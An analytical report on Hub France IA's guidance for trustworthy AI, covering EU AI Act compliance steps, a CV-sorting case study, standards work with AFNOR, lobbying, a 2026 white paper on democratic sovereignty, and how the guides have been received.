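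Two kinds of AI system are easy to miss. Suppliers increasingly build AI into ordinary software, where users may not notice it. Employees also use "shadow AI", tools the organisation has not approved, such as a public chatbot or a small online subscription that a department bought on its own. The IT department will not know about all of these, so the group recommends questionnaires and interviews in every department. It expects people to cooperate if they understand the reasons, but employees who have broken a rule have a motive to stay silent. Promising not to punish those who come forward would probably help.

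Full assessments take a lot of legal and security staff's time, so the organisation first screens each system with a short questionnaire, usually of 10 to 30 questions. It covers the system's risk class under the AI Act, personal data, cybersecurity, and other risks that matter to the organisation, such as damage to its reputation. If the risk is high and the expected benefit low, the group advises against starting the project.

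Systems that need more attention then go through up to three assessments. The data protection officer examines the effects on people's privacy and rights, the security team looks at possible attacks, and the project team reviews each stage of the system's life. For the project team's review, the group points to ALTAI and to MIT's collection of more than 1,600 AI risks. The team ranks the risks it finds and plans how to remove or reduce them. It can borrow controls from the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or, for cyberattacks, from the security group's white paper. The assessments and plans have to be repeated at each stage, since new risks can appear.

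### An illustrative case: buying a CV-sorting tool

Suppose a large company buys a subscription to a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. Recruiters see the ranking and choose whom to interview. The process would require roughly the following:

| Step | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Register | The supplier; the responsible manager; the purpose; the applicants affected; what is known of the training data; links to other systems |
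| Pre-screening | High-risk under the AI Act; personal data; access to recruitment files; harm to reputation if the ranking is biased |
| Data protection assessment | Which CV details the tool needs; how long to keep them; the harm a wrong ranking could do; safeguards |
| Supplier clauses | Information about the model; rules on the handling of data; maintenance |

The risk class comes from Annex III of the Act, which covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. *Texte Définitif du Règlement IA en Français avec Table des Matières* (2024), a French edition of the law, includes this annex. The Act exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task, but Hub France IA notes in the banking paper that a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Ranking applicants by their personal details would normally count as profiling, so the supplier normally could not claim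 the exemption by arguing that its tool only prepares a human decision.

The data protection assessment should cover bias in particular. The trustworthy AI group recalls that Amazon created a recruitment tool in 2014 that disadvantaged women for technical jobs. Amazon's staff tried for three years to correct it and then gave up. Deleting the applicant's sex from the CV may not be enough, because a school or a sports club can reveal it. The company should therefore ask for independent bias tests and compare the rankings of men and women among its own applicants.

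Good contract clauses give the company the information it needs, but they don't transfer its duties to the supplier. As a deployer, the company would have to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to trained people with real authority, monitor the tool and keep its logs. If the recruiters had the tool retrained on the company's past hires, the company might become a provider, which would make it responsible for the conformity assessment, the CE marking that declares the product compliant, and registration in an EU database.

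The process also has a gap, because the group pre-screens a system only once, when the organisation first identifies it. If managers later use the CV tool to decide on promotions, the original answers no longer describe what it does. The company should repeat the questionnaire whenever the purpose changes.

### Training and the first steps

Article 4 of the Act has required organisations since February 2025 to make sure that their staff know enough about AI. The trustworthy AI group offers five rules for doing so:

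1. Adapt the training to how far AI affects each job.
2. Train people more often, in short modules with practical exercises.
3. Strengthen human skills such as critical thinking, creativity and ethical judgement.
4. Teach AI specialists about bias, explainability and environmental impact.
5. Stay humble about a technology that is still developing, and accept that mistakes will happen.

The first rule is the most useful, because someone whose job hardly involves AI needs the basics, while someone whose job is disappearing needs retraining for another. The reasoning behind the third rule is weaker, because it rests on the group's claim that AI has no intelligence or creativity, which was already doubtful in 2025 and is more so now. The advice itself still holds, because employees need to question a system's answers however capable it is.

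The group proposes a five-part plan for organisations that have not begun: assess their current position, set up governance and principles, list their systems, train their staff and build the checks into project management. Automated testing comes only after this groundwork. For the initial assessment, the group suggests a survey in which people rate their understanding of AI from 1 to 10 and identify which everyday tools contain it. The second exercise is useful because people can overestimate their understanding.

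### The timetable after the 2026 changes

The AI Act applies in stages. According to an earlier report from the Council of the European Union, the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III start on 2 August 2026, with a possible extension. The European Commission had proposed that extension in November 2025 as part of an "omnibus" package of simplifications. Parliament completed its first reading in June 2026, according to the Council's *Résultat de la première lecture du Parlement européen* (2026), and the EU then amended the Act.

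| Rules | Original start | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices; staff training | 2 February 2025 | – |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | – |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the latest |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

The last column shows what the Commission proposed; the binding dates are in the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Under the text that the Council of the European Union (2026) published, the Commission can also limit some duties for products whose own safety rules already give equal protection.

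In July 2026, France was still settling who would enforce the AI Act. *Encadrement et surveillance de l'IA dans le secteur financier* (2026), a presentation that month by the ACPR, the French banking and insurance supervisor, assumes that the ACPR will oversee certain uses of AI in finance, but Parliament had not yet approved this.

Because of the postponement, the compass group's July 2024 calendar and the banking paper's statement that companies would have two years to comply are out of date. The compass group's recommended order of work still holds. Hub France IA's later sheet, *Documentation technique du système d'IA*, leaves some details open until the European technical standards appear, which the group expected in the second half of 2026. The trustworthy AI report depends much less on the dates. The company with the CV tool has more time to prepare for its high-risk duties, but data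 protection law already applies to every applicant the tool ranks.

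## Standards work, public positions and reception

The European technical standards that the compass group is waiting for will settle much of what the AI Act means in practice. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and the standards set out how a company can measure and document this. European standards bodies write "harmonised" standards at the Commission's request, and if a provider follows one, the authorities presume that its system meets the matching legal requirement. Companies that help write the standards can therefore shape the rules they will later follow. In October 2022, Hub France IA and AFNOR, the French national standards body, began a 16-month project to involve more French companies in this work.

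### The platform with AFNOR

The project was part of a publicly funded programme, the "Grand Défi" (grand challenge) on making AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable. Hub France IA's *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA* explains that the state gave AFNOR the work on standards and a consortium called Confiance.ai the work on engineering tools. The Hub gives no budget figure for the platform itself, which consisted of online workshops, a LinkedIn group and a website.

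Two introductory talks in the summer of 2022 attracted 73 and 39 people. A launch meeting and eight workshops followed between October 2022 and April 2023, with 251 attendances in all. The launch drew 46 people, two sessions on ethics drew 19 and 30, and the banking group's presentation of its work on risk drew only 10. In its December 2023 presentation, Hub France IA counts "more than 200 participants", but this seems to add up the attendance at each session, so someone who came to three sessions would count three times. The Hub does not name the organisations that took part. It only divides them into users and providers of AI, and rates how well prepared each side was:

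| Topic | Users | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Training and responsibility | Low | Medium |
| Bias | Low | High |
| Regulation and data governance | Medium | Medium |
| Explainability and transparency | Medium | Not rated |
| Environmental impact | Not rated | Low |

These ratings are impressions from the discussions; the organisers did not test anyone. The "high" rating for bias means that providers knew about the problem, partly because bias also makes a model less accurate. They said they could not always correct it when a customer's data contained too few examples of a situation.

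Providers feared very high compliance costs, including the price of the standards, which companies have to buy and small firms said they could hardly afford. People without legal training found the draft AI Act hard to read, and both providers and users worried about how it would fit with the GDPR. Users wanted instructions for dealing with bias and a clear division of responsibility.

The organisers recommended a catalogue of AI risks, trustworthiness criteria that start-ups can apply, and a guide that matches each system to the relevant standards. They also wanted a legal and ethical guide for data scientists, a method for measuring environmental impact, and a defined role for an "AI ethicist", similar to a data protection officer. The ethics guide and the compass group's sheets have since covered part of this list, but the Hub has little control over the price of standards.

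The closing report overstates the law by presenting harmonised standards as necessary for compliance and third-party assessment as compulsory for every high-risk system. Under the adopted Act, the standards are voluntary, and the providers of most systems in Annex III, such as CV-sorting tools, assess their own products. The workshops took place before the European Parliament had settled its position in June 2023, so companies were reacting to a draft.

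The project's final aim was to recruit people to write standards, but the Hub does not say how many joined. The project is good evidence of what some French companies worried about in 2022 and 2023, but it provides little evidence of whether they influenced any standard.

### Lobbying and the 40 measures

The Hub also tried to influence the law directly. According to ActuIA's profile, the Hub co-founded the European AI Forum, a federation of AI associations, in 2020. Hub France IA says it used the Forum to pass comments to parliamentarians while the EU institutions negotiated the final text of the AI Act. It also lobbied the French president's office and presented the Commission with a study of the Act's likely impact, which it had produced with German partners.

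In February 2024 came Hub France IA's *Intelligence Artificielle Générative* (2024), a list of 40 measures to make France and Europe leaders in generative AI within five years. Most are industrial policy. The Hub asked for:

- public and private investment of several tens of billions of euros;
- easier access to European supercomputers;
- a fixed share of public contracts for French start-ups;
- a tax incentive for large listed companies to spend 10% of their IT budgets on European products.

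Five of the 40 measures deal with risk and regulation. The Hub wanted the AI Act to apply gradually. It also wanted companies to have practical help and a way to report problems, so that the authorities could adjust the most troublesome rules. Its other requests were for compliance tools, the use of American guidance on cyberattacks, and more research on trustworthiness.

Some of the ethics group's concerns reappear elsewhere in the list, such as in a measure to teach people that a simple search does not need a large language model. But the list does not include a right for affected people to contest what a system does, which the ethics group wanted. The Hub also names insecure "click work" as a risk of generative AI, but its only measure on the number of jobs is an observatory that would track employment along with other effects.

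The EU has since moved to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which fits the Hub's request for gradual application. Many companies and several governments also wanted a delay, so the move is not evidence that the Hub's lobbying worked.

### The white paper on democracy and sovereignty

The ethics guide asks project teams whether they need AI at all. In their April 2026 white paper, Cronel and colleagues similarly ask society as a whole what AI should be for and who decides. They define sovereignty as a people's capacity to choose the course of its society without depending on foreign or private interests. A country could own all its AI and still lack this "democratic sovereignty" if nobody had debated what the systems were for.

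One of the paper's four scenarios, drafted with a language model, illustrates the difference. It is set in France in 2031, where algorithms for social housing and benefits run on national infrastructure. A "social fragility" score decides who receives certain benefits. Contractors wrote its criteria and IT directors approved them, without input from elected representatives or citizens. French ownership of the computers does not help people whom the score wrongly excludes.

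The white paper proposes citizens' conventions to define what counts as a successful use of AI, and a "public service of the algorithm" to make the state's automated decisions transparent and explainable. It also proposes that employers discuss AI with their staff. These measures would give the people affected a larger role than the earlier guides do, which let a company decide whom to consult. However, the white paper is much less practical, because it ends with a table of ideas for someone else to turn into a plan, whereas the ethics group told a team what to record and check.

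Its most useful idea for a company is that sovereignty depends on how easily it can leave a supplier. A firm that can move its data out of an American product within a day may be freer than one that cannot get its data out of a French product. Before signing a contract, a buyer can test how easily data can be moved out.

On the AI Act, Cronel and colleagues continue the argument that the banks made in 2021. They say European regulation is necessary because the market will not produce the same safeguards, but they consider it incomplete. Large American platforms can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small European firms, and some duties apply before the technical standards exist. They also make the new point that regulation cannot make up for a lack of investment and computing power.

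The team also surveyed the Hub's members and partners. Respondents gave social divisions an average priority of 4.38 out of 5, ahead of society's capacity to deliberate (4.27) and technological sovereignty (3.88). Most had begun training their staff, but AI governance and assessments of AI's effect on jobs were often missing or unfinished. The trustworthy AI report had explained how to set up such governance months earlier, so even organisations close to the Hub had not all followed its recommendations.

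Cronel and colleagues report over 40 survey responses in one place and over 30 in another, and most respondents supplied AI products. The survey is too small and too dominated by suppliers to support their claim that the result is representative of professionals working on these issues.

### Who uses the guides

Most figures on the Hub's reach come from the Hub itself. For 2023, Hub France IA reports more than 500 participants in its webinars and more than 20,000 views for its conferences. These figures suggest that it has an audience, but they don't measure whether it has changed how companies build AI. The Hub also planned a "trustworthy AI label" for 2024, which could have identified companies that met its criteria. It is unclear whether the Hub ever awarded the label.

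Press coverage adds little. The trade publication ActuIA calls the 40 measures "ambitious" and lists the association's achievements, but its profile is friendly and does not assess the work. BNP Paribas's account of the banking group does not cover what the banks did with their paper afterwards.

The best outside evidence of how the Hub's work has been received is *Trustworthy AI*, a June 2026 position paper from the French defence and technology company Thales. Its reading list includes three documents that the Hub wrote or co-wrote: the second edition of the ethics guide, the trustworthy AI report with Wavestone, and a 2024 report on AI and the environment. The list's three levels are laws and standards, then recommendations from bodies such as the CNIL and the OECD, then professional documents, where the Hub appears alongside Numeum, Microsoft and Google.

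The citation shows that specialists at Thales, a large company, knew the guides and thought them worth reading, but not that Thales used them. Thales relies on other sources for its definitions, including the HLEG, the OECD and international standards. Its account of its own practice covers an internal programme that began in 2019 and a 2022 ethics charter, both older than the Hub's ethics guide.

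None of these sources independently evaluates the guides or describes an organisation that applied one. Some use may have gone unreported, because companies seldom publish their internal checklists and the ethics guide's public-domain (CC0) licence does not require them to credit the Hub. The number of publications or members cannot substitute for evidence of evaluation or use. Better evidence would be a company's completed maturity grid, together with a decision that changed because of it.

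The white paper gives a small example of the openness the guides recommend. Cronel and colleagues list the AI tools they used to transcribe interviews and summarise sources, and report that the tools sometimes misquoted people and flattened original views. The writers checked the results by hand and found that AI had shifted their work from writing to checking.

### Comparison with Confiance.ai

Confiance.ai, the engineering side of the same Grand Défi, had far greater resources than a group of volunteers. It ran with state funding from 2021 to September 2024, and its 13 founding members included Airbus, Renault, Thales and INRIA. According to *Confiance.ai Day*, a March 2024 account by CEA-List, one of the research partners, the programme had published 120 documents and offered more than 60 software components, about half of which it had developed itself. The components help engineers with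 tasks such as managing data, testing robustness and estimating the uncertainty of predictions.

The gas company Air Liquide used AI to count gas bottles in its inventory, but rain, snow and darkness caused errors. The ethics group's advice to describe the conditions in which a system will work could have led a team to notice the problem, but solving it took engineering. Air Liquide used generative AI to remove raindrops and snowflakes from the images and turn night scenes into day, so the counting model could work without retraining. CEA-List reports a precision above 98%.

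At Renault, an AI system could already inspect the welds on vehicle frames, but quality managers hesitated to rely on it, especially for critical welds. The programme's partners tested how robust the system was, how well people could explain its results and how to monitor it. These tests required tools, which a checklist of recommended tests could not have supplied.

The results come from the programme's own partners, so they are not an independent evaluation either. But they include the company's name, the task and the method, which makes them more specific than any of the evidence for the Hub's guides.

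Engineering tools can measure how often a weld inspector makes mistakes, but they cannot be used to decide whether a bank should prefer equal approval rates to equal opportunity, or whether a company should rank job applicants by machine at all. The Hub's guides are more useful for these questions. A small firm that buys a chatbot also has little use for a method designed for aircraft and cars.

### The debate over industry-written guidance

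The main argument for letting companies write ethics guides is that they know where the practical problems are. Hub France IA likewise presents the ethics guide as a product of shared experience. Participants in the AFNOR workshops had asked for guides that data scientists could use. A free text that anyone may adapt is especially valuable to small firms that struggle to pay for standards.

The main objection is that the writers may profit from their own advice, and the 2026 white paper by Cronel and colleagues contains examples. Its sponsor, Sigma Nova, sells a "modular" platform that lets customers switch between AI models. In the main text, the company's co-founder recommends modular platforms as the way to avoid depending on one supplier. Matthieu Olivier of La Poste, one of the four main writers, praises a digital resilience index that La Poste supports, and the paper recommends that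 public bodies and companies adopt it. Two other writers present their own firms' products in separate boxes.

The paper discloses its contributors' employers, and the advice may be right. Being able to change suppliers is useful whoever recommends it. But advice to buy a product or set up a new structure warrants more caution than advice to keep a record of decisions, which costs little and which readers can easily judge.

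The guidance is also voluntary, so a company that downloads the ethics guide and ignores it faces no consequences. Respondents to the 2026 survey strongly supported rules on auditing and transparency, which suggests that people close to the Hub do not think voluntary action is enough.

The people affected by AI have little say in what the guides recommend. The ethics guide's contributors came mostly from companies, public bodies and research, and the white paper lists only one trade-union official, Luc Mathieu of the CFDT, among the people consulted. Cronel and colleagues argue that social dialogue gives AI at work a legitimacy that employers acting alone cannot. The same reasoning applies to the guides. Borrowers and job applicants would probably notice different problems than banks and software suppliers do, and the Hub could invite consumer groups and unions to help write the next edition.
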